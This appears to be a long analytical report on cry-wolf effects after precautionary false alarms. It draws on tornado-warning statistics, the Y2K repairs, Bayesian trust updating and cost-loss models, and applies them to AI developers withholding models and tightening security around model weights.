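# Cry-wolf effects and lost credibility after precautionary false alarms

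## Background: false alarms, precautions and the protection of AI models

A cry-wolf effect occurs when people become less willing to heed a warning because earlier warnings were false alarms. The name comes from the fable of the shepherd boy who lied about a wolf so often that nobody came when a real one appeared. Much of the research on the effect concerns weather. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) describes a common belief among weather safety professionals that if forecasters warn too often, the public will grow complacent and stop taking shelter. The worry is that forecasters' honest mistakes reduce trust in the same way as the boy's lies.

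The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence. Suppose a developer judges that a new model might be dangerous and restricts access to it, which slows work and makes customers wait, and no harm follows. If the developer has a model two years later that really is dangerous, its staff, its investors and the government may be less willing to accept the same protection again. Parts of this scenario have already happened. OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and the harm it feared did not appear, and critics accused Anthropic of crying wolf when it restricted Claude Mythos in 2026.

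### Hits, misses and false alarms

Forecasters sort outcomes in a two-by-two table, by whether they issued a warning and whether the event happened. A warning followed by the event is a hit, a warning with no event is a false alarm, an event with no warning is a miss, and no warning with no event is an all clear.

A small set of real numbers comes from Sergeant John Finley, who in March 1884 began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR gives his results in *Finley Tornados*:

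| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | Hit: 28 | False alarm: 72 |
| **No tornado forecast** | Miss: 23 | All clear: 2,680 |

The false alarm ratio is the number of false alarms divided by all the warnings issued:

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + hits) = 72 / (72 + 28) = 72%

The modern share of false alarms is close to Finley's. Trainor and colleagues put it at 74% for American tornado warnings over the five years before their study. The comparison is loose, because Finley forecast for whole regions, while a modern warning covers a stated area for a stated time.

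A similarly named measure, the false alarm *rate*, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of occasions on which the event did not occur, as the meteorological training programme EUMeTrain defines it in *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*. For Finley's forecasts, that is 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%. The false alarm ratio is the relevant measure for cry-wolf effects, because people who receive warnings notice how many were wrong and have no reason to count the quiet days without warnings.

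Finley preferred a third number, the share of all forecasts that were correct, which was 96.6%. A critic pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. That forecaster would also have missed all 51 tornadoes. When events are rare, anyone who judges a source of warnings by how often it is right will tend to prefer one that never warns.

A forecaster can judge the odds well and still have a high false alarm ratio. Every source has a warning threshold, the probability of harm at which it warns or protects. If a forecaster warns whenever the chance of a tornado reaches one in four, three out of four warnings given right at that threshold will be false, even if the forecaster's odds are perfect. With a higher threshold, the forecaster would give fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes.

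The table is harder to fill in for AI. A developer that has withheld one model has a false alarm ratio of either 0% or 100%, and neither figure is much evidence of its judgement. It is also harder to know which column a case belongs in, because people can see whether a tornado touched down, but a competent thief of computer files tries to leave no sign.

### Model weights and the cost of protecting them

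Much of the protection of AI models concerns their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The American research organisation RAND explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why a thief would want them more than anything else a developer owns. Weights are the end product of the data, computing power and engineering that went into training. A thief avoids the cost of that training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief pays only to run the finished model, which RAND estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

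Weights are also easier to guard than most of what a developer knows, because they form a single digital object. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how can leak in a brief conversation.

Developers cannot recall an AI model once someone else has a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that when developers publish a model on purpose, websites can later remove the files, which stops casual users, but anyone who has stored a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. The same is true of a stolen copy, which is worse in other ways because the thief can remove the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests, and has no reputation or customers to lose. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, also warns that a rival state could erase years of a country's technological lead with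 one theft.

RAND knew of one certain case, and a second debatable one, of a leading model leaking irretrievably, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two statements are consistent if a leak does not count as a theft. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, so the lack of confirmed thefts is less reassuring than it looks. It could mean that security worked, that nobody tried, or that a theft succeeded without becoming public.

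RAND's report also introduced the five security levels that most later discussion uses. Each level is defined by the attackers a system can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, SL2 stops professionals making opportunistic attempts, and SL3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

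*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. This is one outside estimate and should carry limited weight. If it is about right, the next level for these companies is SL4, which RAND expected to require significantly greater sacrifices of productivity, convenience and efficiency than the levels below it. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

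The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what working under SL5, the top level, would be like. It specifies a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the machines that handle the weights sit in sealed enclaves, each enclave confined to one building, and run only tested and signed code. Any transfer out of an enclave above a set limit must use encrypted physical media. Developers who now spread training across distant data centres might have to stop doing so, which the draft lists as an open problem.

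Experts disagreed about such measures well before any false alarm could explain the disagreement. Among the people RAND interviewed, some thought that model weights could not be secure unless the number of employees with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a deep cut unnecessary or unjustified. A few thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker. So a company may turn down SL5 simply because its decision-makers judged that the protection was not worthwhile, rather than because earlier false alarms made them distrust warnings.

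Secure buildings take years to plan and construct, and chip makers take years to add security features to their designs. Thiergart and colleagues argue that developers cannot retrofit these things when the need becomes urgent. They aim to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, in a form that a company could switch on within six months of deciding to. Somebody therefore has to approve the spending before there is a model that needs this protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting on a new technology before the evidence is strong risks useless rules (a false alarm, in the table's terms), while waiting risks serious harm (a miss).

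A company can relax an unnecessary security rule next month, but it can never recover a stolen file. This is a good reason to lock down any single model early and whenever there is doubt. But a company that does this for many models also builds a growing record of precautions that no visible event ever justified.

### Three kinds of precaution

Taking a precaution means protecting against a possible harm without claiming that it will probably occur. Discussions of AI and crying wolf often fail to distinguish between warning the public, withholding a model, and imposing a security rule inside a company, although these acts place different demands on different people.

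A public warning tells outsiders that something is dangerous and usually asks them to act. In August 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported on an open letter calling for the pace of AI development to be controlled. Such a letter is aimed at voters, journalists and legislators, and if they stop listening, no law follows. This is the act that most resembles a tornado warning, but a tornado warning covers a stated area and period, so anyone can check afterwards whether it came true. Warnings about AI rarely give an end date, so each listener has to decide how long to wait before calling them false.

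A developer can withhold its own model, fully or partly, without anyone's permission. It can keep the model entirely to itself, let people use it through a website or programming interface, or let anyone download the weights. It can also publish the model in steps, from smaller or restricted versions to the full one, which is called a staged release. Customers, outside researchers and rival developers are affected by these decisions but cannot force the company to publish. Their cooperation still matters, because withholding achieves little if a rival who thinks the danger is imaginary builds a similar model and gives it away.

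The third act, a security rule, governs the company's own employees. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied a stricter set of protections, its AI Safety Level 3 Standard, to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The standard includes more than 100 security controls. Two people must authorise any access to the weights, for instance, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so that a thief copying such large files would take long enough to be noticed. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed any of these protections. Its policy required the stricter standard for any model that had reached a set level of capability or that the company could not yet show to be safely below it. Work on the protections had begun earlier, when the company's latest model did not require them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*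 (2025).

Opus 4 also shows that a company can tighten security around a model without withholding it, since Anthropic guarded the weights more closely and put the model on sale at the same time. A customer might never have noticed the security rule, while an engineer who needed a second person's approval would have met it at work. If the rule later came to look unnecessary, the engineer, rather than the customer, would have a grievance, and their managers, who pay for the controls and answer for missed deadlines, might have a different one.

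One audience can therefore lose faith without another doing so. Newspaper readers who remember GPT-2 as an overreaction do not decide who can open files at Anthropic. Their scepticism could still affect the company indirectly, through legislators who decline to require strong security or investors who doubt that it is worth paying for, but any claim that it does needs evidence.

### From precaution to lost support

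For caution now to weaken protection later, a chain of events has to run all the way through:

precaution → verdict of "false alarm" → lower credibility → lower compliance or support

Credibility here means how likely an audience thinks a source's warning is to be true. Compliance means doing what a warning or security rule asks. Support is the looser equivalent of compliance for people who are not bound by the rule but can fund it, legislate for it or block it.

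*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) surveyed residents of a tornado-prone region of the United States about the National Weather Service, which issues tornado warnings. People who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the agency less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take protective action in response to a hypothetical warning. The study then matched the answers to archives of actual warnings and tornadoes. People's beliefs about accuracy depended partly on their experience of these events, and partly on their knowledge and demographic characteristics.

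This is useful evidence that the links can connect, but it has two limits. Respondents said what they would do, and they might act differently in practice. The errors also included missed tornadoes as well as false alarms, so a source cannot protect its credibility just by warning less.

Any step in this chain can also fail. The verdict is the least official step. As Trainor and colleagues note, the National Weather Service has no procedure for telling the public that a warning proved false, so people form their own impressions. Some may never hear that a precaution turned out to be unnecessary. Others may hear but still think it was sensible, as most people do of wearing a seat belt after a safe journey. Even those who lose trust may keep complying because the rule is easy to follow or their employer enforces it.

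A hypothetical example shows how the effect of a perceived false alarm can shrink before it changes behaviour. Suppose 60% of an audience calls a past precaution a false alarm, half of those people trust the developer less as a result, and a third of that half would act differently next time. That is 10% of the audience. In a town under a tornado warning, 10% fewer people sheltering could mean deaths. Among a company's engineers, the same 10% might complain but still comply. But a handful of directors control the budget for a secure data centre, and they have to approve it years in advance, with no benefit yet to show from the last one. If two or three of them changed their minds, that could be enough to block the funding.

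## When a precaution counts as a false alarm

The directors in that example would be acting on a judgment that an earlier precaution had been a false alarm. But they would have observed only that the company took a precaution and that they saw no harm afterward. The danger may never have existed. It may have been real but, like most risks, not come to pass, or the precaution may have stopped it. The harm may also have happened without anyone noticing. Each of these possibilities calls for a different judgment, but they look the same from outside.

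### What a run of quiet outcomes shows

A source of warnings is calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose a calibrated developer restricts a model whenever it sees a 10% chance of serious harm. Assume for now that the restriction does not affect whether the harm occurs, and that everyone would notice any harm. In nine out of ten cases, no harm will occur. The chance of no harm in five cases in a row is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. Five precautions without harm are therefore not proof of poor judgement, because this is the most likely result even when the developer judges the risk well.

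A common statistical convention treats a result as surprising if it would occur less than 5% of the time. By that standard the developer's record becomes surprising only after 29 quiet precautions in a row, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is the first to fall below 5%. The number depends heavily on the warning threshold:

| Chance of harm in each case | Chance that five precautions in a row come to nothing | Quiet precautions in a row before the record is surprising |
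|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 25% | 24% | 11 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

Five warnings that pass without harm are evidence against a source that put the chance of harm at 50% each time, but very weak evidence against one that put it at 10%. If the chance were 10% each time, a run of harmless outcomes would have to reach 29 before its probability fell below 5%. A developer that restricted two models a year would need more than fourteen years to accumulate that many cases. If a developer says only that a model "could be dangerous", listeners have to guess what probability it meant, and those who hear "probably" will lose patience much sooner than the record justifies.

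The same arithmetic also limits what a critic can conclude about the danger itself. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed surgeons who reported that some complication had never happened to their patients. After *n* operations without the complication, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence, or 10% after thirty operations. This approximation works only for more than about thirty cases, but the exact calculation for five gives an upper limit of 45%. So if someone took five precautions and nothing happened, the feared event could still have had a nearly even chance of happening each time.

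A short record still provides some evidence, though it is weak. Suppose a developer takes precautions against risks it puts at 10%, and an observer thinks it is either right or an alarmist whose risks are really only 1%. The chance that none of five such risks materialises is 59% in the first case and 95% in the second, so an observer who began at even odds should now put the chance of an alarmist at 62%. One who began 90% sure of alarmism should move to 94%, and one who began at 10% should move to 15%, so these two still disagree almost as much as before. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper on events that have not yet occurred, warns that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting advice. It recommends using all the available information to form the starting belief. For a model, that would include tests of what it can do.

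These figures hold only if the cases are independent, and AI precautions often will not be. When a developer restricts five successive models because of one worry, such as computer hacking, the five outcomes are closely linked. If they were always the same, the chance of all five being quiet would be 90% instead of 59%.

### Close calls

Official tornado statistics, like this report so far, sort every outcome strictly into harm or no harm. They count a warning as a false alarm if no tornado occurred, if the weather agency cannot confirm whether one did, or if the tornado struck outside the warned area. A family that saw a funnel cloud cross the next valley might well disagree that their warning was false. Trainor and colleagues found that people vary widely in what they call a false alarm.

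In *False Alarms and Close Calls*, Barnes and colleagues (2007) proposed replacing the division into hits and misses with a graded scale that rates a warning's accuracy by how closely the event matched it. Close calls fall between clear hits and clear false alarms. In these cases, the event nearly happened, or it happened nearby or in a weaker form.

Counting close calls separately from false alarms can change a source's record considerably. If three of ten tornado warnings are hits, three are followed by tornadoes just outside the warned area, and four are followed by no tornado, the official false alarm ratio is 70%. With close calls counted separately, only 40% of the warnings were plainly false. The forecaster's skill is the same either way, but a resident who remembers the close calls as close calls has much less reason to ignore the next siren.

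One weakness of grading is that a source with a reputation to protect can call almost anything a close call. For tornadoes, distance and wind speed limit this somewhat. A security team would have to decide how far an intruder must get before the attempt counts. Reaching the servers next to the model weights would surely qualify, while a fraudulent email that one employee opened probably would not. Outsiders may never learn of either. Experts told RAND that most state attacks stay secret, so the public cannot count the hits and close calls among them.

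### The Year 2000 problem

A precaution that works can also make the threat seem small, because people see little damage and don't realize that the precaution prevented more. Writers on disasters call this the preparedness paradox. The standard example is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. The historian Zachary Loeb, interviewed in KSJD's *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024), said that people often remember a crisis as a joke because someone did what it required.

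Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and get ages, expiry dates and the order of records wrong. Organisations around the world spent, by rough estimates, $300 billion to $500 billion finding and repairing the affected systems. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that 80% of the failures that did occur were insignificant, 16% briefly interrupted a service and 4% interrupted one significantly. On a graded scale the warning was a weak hit, but much of the public took it for a false alarm.

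The best evidence that the repairs mattered comes from tests in which engineers set clocks forward. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes several. When a Swedish nuclear utility ran one in 1998, the reactor's computers shut the reactor down. In a test at a Chrysler car plant, the security system let nobody in or out. Some faults escaped the repairs. A computer system used in nine British hospitals began miscalculating women's ages in January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Thomas had led Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte and so had a stake in the reputation of that work, but the reactor shutdown did not depend on his judgment.

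Both sides can cite tests by the food company Kraft. It examined 832 industrial controllers and found that 10% used dates and that 4% of those, about three controllers, had a fault. Any one of these faults could have halted a production line, and Kraft could not have known which controllers were faulty without checking them all.

The economist John Quiggin had argued in print before January 2000 that the Y2K danger was overstated, so his scepticism was not hindsight. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) concluded that most of the money spent on preparations was wasted. Many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999, some of them poorly prepared, and no critical system had failed. Small firms and schools that had done nothing had few problems when they reopened in January, and neither did Italy have many, although it had started preparing very late. Quiggin thought that critical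 systems deserved vigorous repair, but that other systems should have been fixed only when they broke.

Italy is a poor natural experiment for whether Y2K precautions were needed, even though it appeared to skip them and came to no harm. Umpleby reports that when Italy's Y2K coordinator asked the main utilities about their systems, they replied that the work was already done. Multinational companies had apparently been working with them without telling the government. Late starters also paid less for the same work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, reported that the cost of repairing a line of business code had fallen from a dollar or two to a few pennies as automated tools improved. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that software makers distributed their corrections worldwide, which protected users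 who had prepared nothing. Quiggin fairly objected to this kind of argument that if borrowing other countries' work was enough for Italy, Australia could have done it too. But not every country could have waited for another to go first.

The small businesses are harder to explain. Shared corrections may have helped them, but a shop whose till printed the wrong date could fix it the next morning. Thomas accepts that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat to some extent. The repairs to reactors, hospitals and banks were probably worth having, and much of the checking of office equipment probably was not. Nobody knows how the money was divided between the two, because hardly anyone tried to find out. Australia's official account of a programme estimated to have cost 12 billion Australian dollars was 17 pages long. A National Academies study of the US Air Force's Y2K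 work found surprisingly little analysis by anyone after January 2000, and noted that the lack of catastrophe had led many people to call the problem a hoax.

Whether a precaution counts as a false alarm can also depend on when it is judged. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, defended American Y2K spending by citing what the committee had heard in 1998 and early 1999, when 2% to 3% of the chips embedded in machinery were forecast to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 cut the forecast to 0.001%, but organisations had done most of the work by then. A precaution can be sensible when it begins and still turn out to have been largely unnecessary. In that case, "false alarm" is a fair description of the danger, but it is unfair to use the term to criticise the people who acted.

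Quiggin's most useful observation for other cases is that incentives favoured full repairs. People who recommended them were safe, because they could credit a quiet New Year to the repairs, while people who recommended waiting would have been blamed for a failure and gained little from being right. A profession in that position will tend to do too much, and its own account of its success is weak evidence. In the later essay *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind, with programmers remembering a success and most other people remembering one more panic.

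### What could show that a security precaution was unnecessary

Y2K had a fixed date, and its failures were mostly visible. Precautions for AI models are harder to judge because the threat has no fixed date and failures may not be visible. People can check a tornado warning within about an hour, but someone who steals model weights leaves the original in place and may keep the copy for years before using it. If a developer withholds a model altogether, nobody can observe what the public would have done with it.

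Computer security has a general form of this difficulty. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. Suppose a security team says that a company must require two people to approve any access to its model weights. To refute that, a critic would need an example of a company that was secure without the rule, but can only point to one that has had no known theft so far. The claim that the rule is enough, however, would be refuted by a single theft at a company that followed it. Requirements can therefore only "ratchet upward", as another version of the paper, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, puts it, because evidence can add requirements but never remove them.

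This point is about proof, but companies drop security rules on weaker evidence. They need to know whether a control is worth its burden given the attackers they expect, and several kinds of evidence can help them judge this.

A company can test whether a security control is needed by hiring skilled attackers, switching off the control on a copy of its systems that holds nothing valuable, and seeing whether they get further than they do with it on. If they do not, the control adds little against attackers of that skill. The result is weaker evidence about a leading state agency, which may have better methods and more time. Records of blocked attempts also help. If an approval rule has stopped an improper request, it has been of some use. But a record with no blocked requests doesn't show that the rule is useless, because it may have deterred people from trying.

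Comparing a careful company with less protected ones is weaker evidence than it seems. A careless company would look safe if its thefts went unnoticed. A thief who can choose will also go to the easier target, so the careful company may have few recorded thefts because of the rule being tested.

Better evidence comes from finding out what the model can do. If later tests show that it lacks the dangerous ability, or if equally capable models become freely available and the feared harm does not follow, then keeping that model's weights secret was not what prevented the harm. OpenAI's eventual release of the full GPT-2 allowed this kind of check. Anthropic's stricter security for Claude Opus 4 could be checked the same way. If Opus 4 turned out to be safely below the capability level that requires such security, the extra protection would have been unnecessary for that danger. Anthropic could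 still have been right to apply it while the answer was unknown, and the weights would still have been worth stealing because of the money spent developing them.

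## How false alarms change belief, action and the best warning threshold

After people judge a precaution to be a false alarm, rightly or wrongly, they may fear the next danger less, doubt the next warning or stop acting on warnings. *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) gave the first full psychological account of these changes.

Breznitz told volunteers that they would receive an intense electric shock at a set time, and let them watch a clock as the moment approached. None had felt the shock beforehand. He then cancelled it and threatened them again, using heart rate and skin conductivity to measure their fear. A cancelled threat left people less afraid of the next one. The drop was larger when the first threat had seemed more probable and when the second resembled it. Telling people why he had cancelled the shock did not restore credibility.

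Some of the experiments also let people protect themselves. The warning ran through three stages over three minutes, and volunteers could act at any point before the shock. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first stage began. Breznitz thought the timing of this decision might explain how fear and protective action were related, so he designed a further experiment that controlled when people had to decide, to try to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on action.

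Cancelling a threatened shock in a laboratory is very different from an institution building a record of warnings over several years, and Breznitz thought the effect was too complicated to study in its natural setting. His work is still relevant to computer security because he distinguished naive dangers, such as storms, from cynical ones, such as enemies who can exploit false alarms. Alexander the Great is said to have marched his cavalry noisily up and down until the opposing king, Porus, stopped reacting. Someone trying to steal model weights could similarly stage harmless intrusions until security staff responded more slowly.

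These experiments do not settle how much a false alarm *ought* to reduce trust. A simple three-step model can help, though all its numbers are illustrative.

### Step 1: belief

Suppose a listener starts out 80% sure that a source of warnings is discerning. If it is, 40% of its alarms are true; otherwise, only 5% are. The source's credibility, meaning the chance that its first alarm is true, is therefore 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5%, or 33%.

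Even a discerning source can raise more false alarms than true ones when the danger is rare. Suppose 10 AI models in 1,000 are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The test flags 9 dangerous models and about 50 safe ones, so roughly 85% of its alarms are false. *False Alarms and Human-Machine Warning Systems*, a study of collision warnings for drivers, lists the rarity of collisions among the reasons for false alarms. It suggests that trust could suffer considerably even when the false alarm rate is low.

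Now the first alarm turns out to be false. A discerning source gives a false alarm 60% of the time and an undiscerning one 95% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the listener's new trust in the source:

trust = (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.48 / 0.67 = 72%

Repeating the calculation gives the effect of further false alarms:

| False alarms so far | Trust that the source is discerning | Chance that the next alarm is true |
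|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 33% |
| 1 | 72% | 30% |
| 2 | 61% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 23% |

If the fourth alarm is true, trust rises to 89%, higher than where it started, because an undiscerning source is hardly ever right. Each false alarm multiplies the odds that the source is discerning by 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63, while each true alarm multiplies them by 0.4/0.05, or 8. One true alarm therefore outweighs four false ones, but only if the listener learns that it was true, and the public seldom hears of a foiled theft of model weights.

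A false alarm also does more damage when the listener expects a good source to be right more often. If the listener expected a discerning source's alarms to come true 80% of the time instead of 40%, a single false alarm would cut trust from 80% to 46%, a larger drop than three false alarms caused at 40%. This is consistent with Breznitz's finding that fear dropped more when the threat had been more probable, although people who start out more afraid also have more fear to lose.

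### Step 2: action

Whether the listener acts depends on the costs as well as the odds. Protection costs an amount C whether or not the harm comes. Doing nothing costs L if the harm comes, so with a probability p of harm it costs p × L on average. If protection prevents the whole loss, acting is the cheaper choice whenever C is less than p × L, or in other words:

act if p > C / L

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to the fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, running to the boy's aid costs $60. If a wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each, the village loses $600. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the villagers should run out whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even if up to nine in ten alarms are false. The villagers in the fable gave up after two or three false alarms. However,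 the calculation assumes that the boy is an honest forecaster, and villagers who suspected he was lying had good reason to put the chance of a wolf much lower.

With the villagers' ratio of 0.1, the listener in step 1 should still act after three false alarms, because the next alarm has a 23% chance of being true. That chance falls below 10% only after the seventh false alarm. With a ratio of 0.3, the listener should act on the first two alarms but ignore the third, because by then the chance is 27%. So whether the same false alarms and the same loss of credibility change behaviour depends on the ratio. A person can distrust a source and still do what it asks, much as the investor David Sacks took the warning about Claude Mythos seriously despite his doubts about Anthropic.

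If the ratio were below 0.05, no number of false alarms would justify ignoring this source, because even an undiscerning source is right 5% of the time. This is a good theoretical reason to expect people to keep heeding warnings of catastrophe despite a poor record, provided that protection is a small burden compared with the catastrophe. This reasoning fails if the listener begins to suspect that the alarms carry no information at all, for instance because the company exaggerates the danger to advertise its product.

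The rule also has to use the costs and losses of the person who decides. An engineer who waits an hour for a second person to approve access to model weights loses that hour, but would bear only a small part of the loss from a theft. The engineer's ratio of cost to loss could be well above 0.3 while the company's is below 0.01.

People don't follow the cost-loss rule this neatly. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), 138 students worked on a task while alarms interrupted them, with 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms true, depending on the condition. For a fixed cost and loss, the rule recommends answering either every alarm in a condition or none of them, and about 10% of the students responded in one of these two ways. The other 90% or so matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The urgency of the alarms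 made only a modest difference.

If the public behaves like those students, any loss of credibility will reduce compliance. A drop in the chance of a true alarm from 33% to 23% would cut responses by about ten percentage points, even where protection was cheap. However, the students were in no real danger, and people with more at stake may be more careful.

People may also respond to an alarm by waiting to check whether it is real. Nautilus reported on the town of Carnation, Washington, where a siren meant to warn of a dam failure had repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident said she would still feel a rush of panic but would wait to find out whether the alarm was real, which was "probably not the right decision". The mayor drove to the evacuation site and found nobody there. The empty site fits her account, though some residents may simply have learned quickly that the alarm was false.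 A few minutes of checking could be fatal in a flood, but may do little harm when applying a rule about who may open a file.

### Step 3: the source's choice

Suppose that acting on a warning causes a loss of 1 and prevents a loss of 100, and that for now everyone complies. A warning then always causes a loss of 1, while silence causes an average loss of 100p, where p is the chance of harm. The two losses are equal when p is 1%, so a source should warn whenever p is higher than that.

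Next suppose that each false alarm also costs 2 in lost future compliance. This cost arises only if the harm does not come, which has a probability of 1 − p:

cost of warning = 1 + 2 × (1 − p)

cost of silence = 100 × p

These are equal when 102p = 3, so the threshold rises to 2.9%, or about 3%. If K is the credibility cost of a false alarm, the general formula is:

threshold = (C + K) / (L + K)

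If a source warns when the chance of an event is exactly 3%, 97 in 100 of those warnings will be false alarms. Protecting credibility can justify issuing fewer warnings, but it does not require avoiding nearly all false alarms.

K, the expected future loss from a false alarm's damage to credibility, depends on how much the false alarm reduces later compliance and how much loss that compliance would have prevented. K would be about 2 if a false alarm reduced compliance by two percentage points and one more event with a loss of 100 were certain to follow. But a later event could be much worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance of one with a loss of 10,000, and each false alarm lowers compliance with that later warning by one percentage point. K is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 10. If compliance fell by ten points, K would be 100.

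| Credibility cost of each false alarm | Best warning threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 50% |

Credibility contributes more to the threshold than the cost of acting whenever K exceeds C, as it already does when K is 2. It dominates the decision only when K is about as large as L, the loss at stake now. The case against overcaution in AI has this form, because it weighs precautions for today's models against protection from a far more dangerous one later. That argument can be sound, but it depends on the assumed fall in compliance, which is a guess for AI precautions. The table shows how far the answer moves when that guess changes from one point to ten.

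K also varies from one false alarm to the next. The listener with a ratio of 0.3 keeps complying after the first false alarm but stops after the second. The listener with a ratio of 0.1 keeps complying through the first six, though each one brings the listener closer to stopping. A source that estimated K from the response to the last false alarm could therefore get a value that is far too high or far too low.

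Counting the credibility lost through misses lowers the threshold again. If a miss causes a credibility loss of M, M is added to the denominator, because silence now does more damage when the harm comes. With K and M both at 100, the best threshold is 101/300, or 34%, instead of 50%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of people working with imperfect automated alarms, describes the researcher Meyer's related distinction between compliance with an alarm and reliance on its silence. A source that raises its threshold to protect compliance will miss more events, and people may then stop taking its silence to mean that they are safe.

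### Roulston and Smith's model of intolerant listeners

The threshold formula treats lost compliance as a cost that comes later. Roulston and Smith instead let it weaken the present warning. In their model, a forecaster with a low threshold gives many false alarms, so fewer people comply with any warning. The simplest version assumes that all forecast probabilities from 0 to 100% are equally common, that the forecasts are reliable, and that the share of people who comply equals the threshold. If acting costs almost nothing, the share of losses that warnings prevent works out as:

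losses prevented = t × (1 − t²)

where t is the threshold. The first factor is the share of people who comply, and the second is the share of losses that a warning precedes.

| Warning threshold | Losses preceded by a warning | People who comply | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 58% | 67% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 19% | 90% | 17% |

The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the cost-loss rule alone would put it near zero. Roulston and Smith noted that Britain's Met Office used a 60% threshold for early warnings of severe weather, and that imperfect compliance could justify a threshold that high.

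The 58% follows directly from the assumption that compliance equals the threshold, so that match is less impressive than it looks. Roulston and Smith then varied how strongly people react to false alarms. They set compliance equal to the threshold raised to a power, where a power of zero means that everyone always complies and higher powers mean less tolerance of false alarms. With a power of 0.2, 40% of people comply at a threshold of 1% and 79% comply at a threshold of 30%. For a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 and a danger that can often be forecast with confidence, 30% was then about the best threshold, and using it cut the expected cost by more than half.

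For rare events, raising the threshold has almost no benefit. A 60% threshold would make sense only if people were very intolerant of false alarms, with a power that may be above 3. At a power of 3, only 22% of people would comply even with a 60% threshold, and raising the threshold from 1% to the best level would then reduce the expected cost by less than 5%. Such people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which forecasters can hardly ever give for rare events. Serious harm from an AI model is probably a rare event. If so, a developer that warned only of risks it put at 60% or more would give up many warnings and gain little from better compliance with the rest.

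Roulston and Smith's solution was to publish probabilities, such as "10%", so that people can judge for themselves how much protection costs them and how many false alarms they will tolerate. A forecaster who only says "warning" or "no warning" has to guess both. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) reports earlier findings that people make better decisions with numerical risk information than with a single best guess, though their decisions still fall short of the best possible.

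The model fits public warnings better than a developer's decision to withhold its own model. A high false alarm ratio does not weaken the developer's present precaution, but it may do harm later, when the company needs other people to fund or accept another one.

### Sawada and colleagues' flood model

In Roulston and Smith's model, compliance depends on the threshold and stays put. Trust in real sources can fall after a bad run and recover after a good one. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated this for a community that lives behind a levee and receives flood warnings. Its preparedness is the average of two quantities, each between 0 and 1:

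preparedness = (memory of past floods + trust in warnings) / 2

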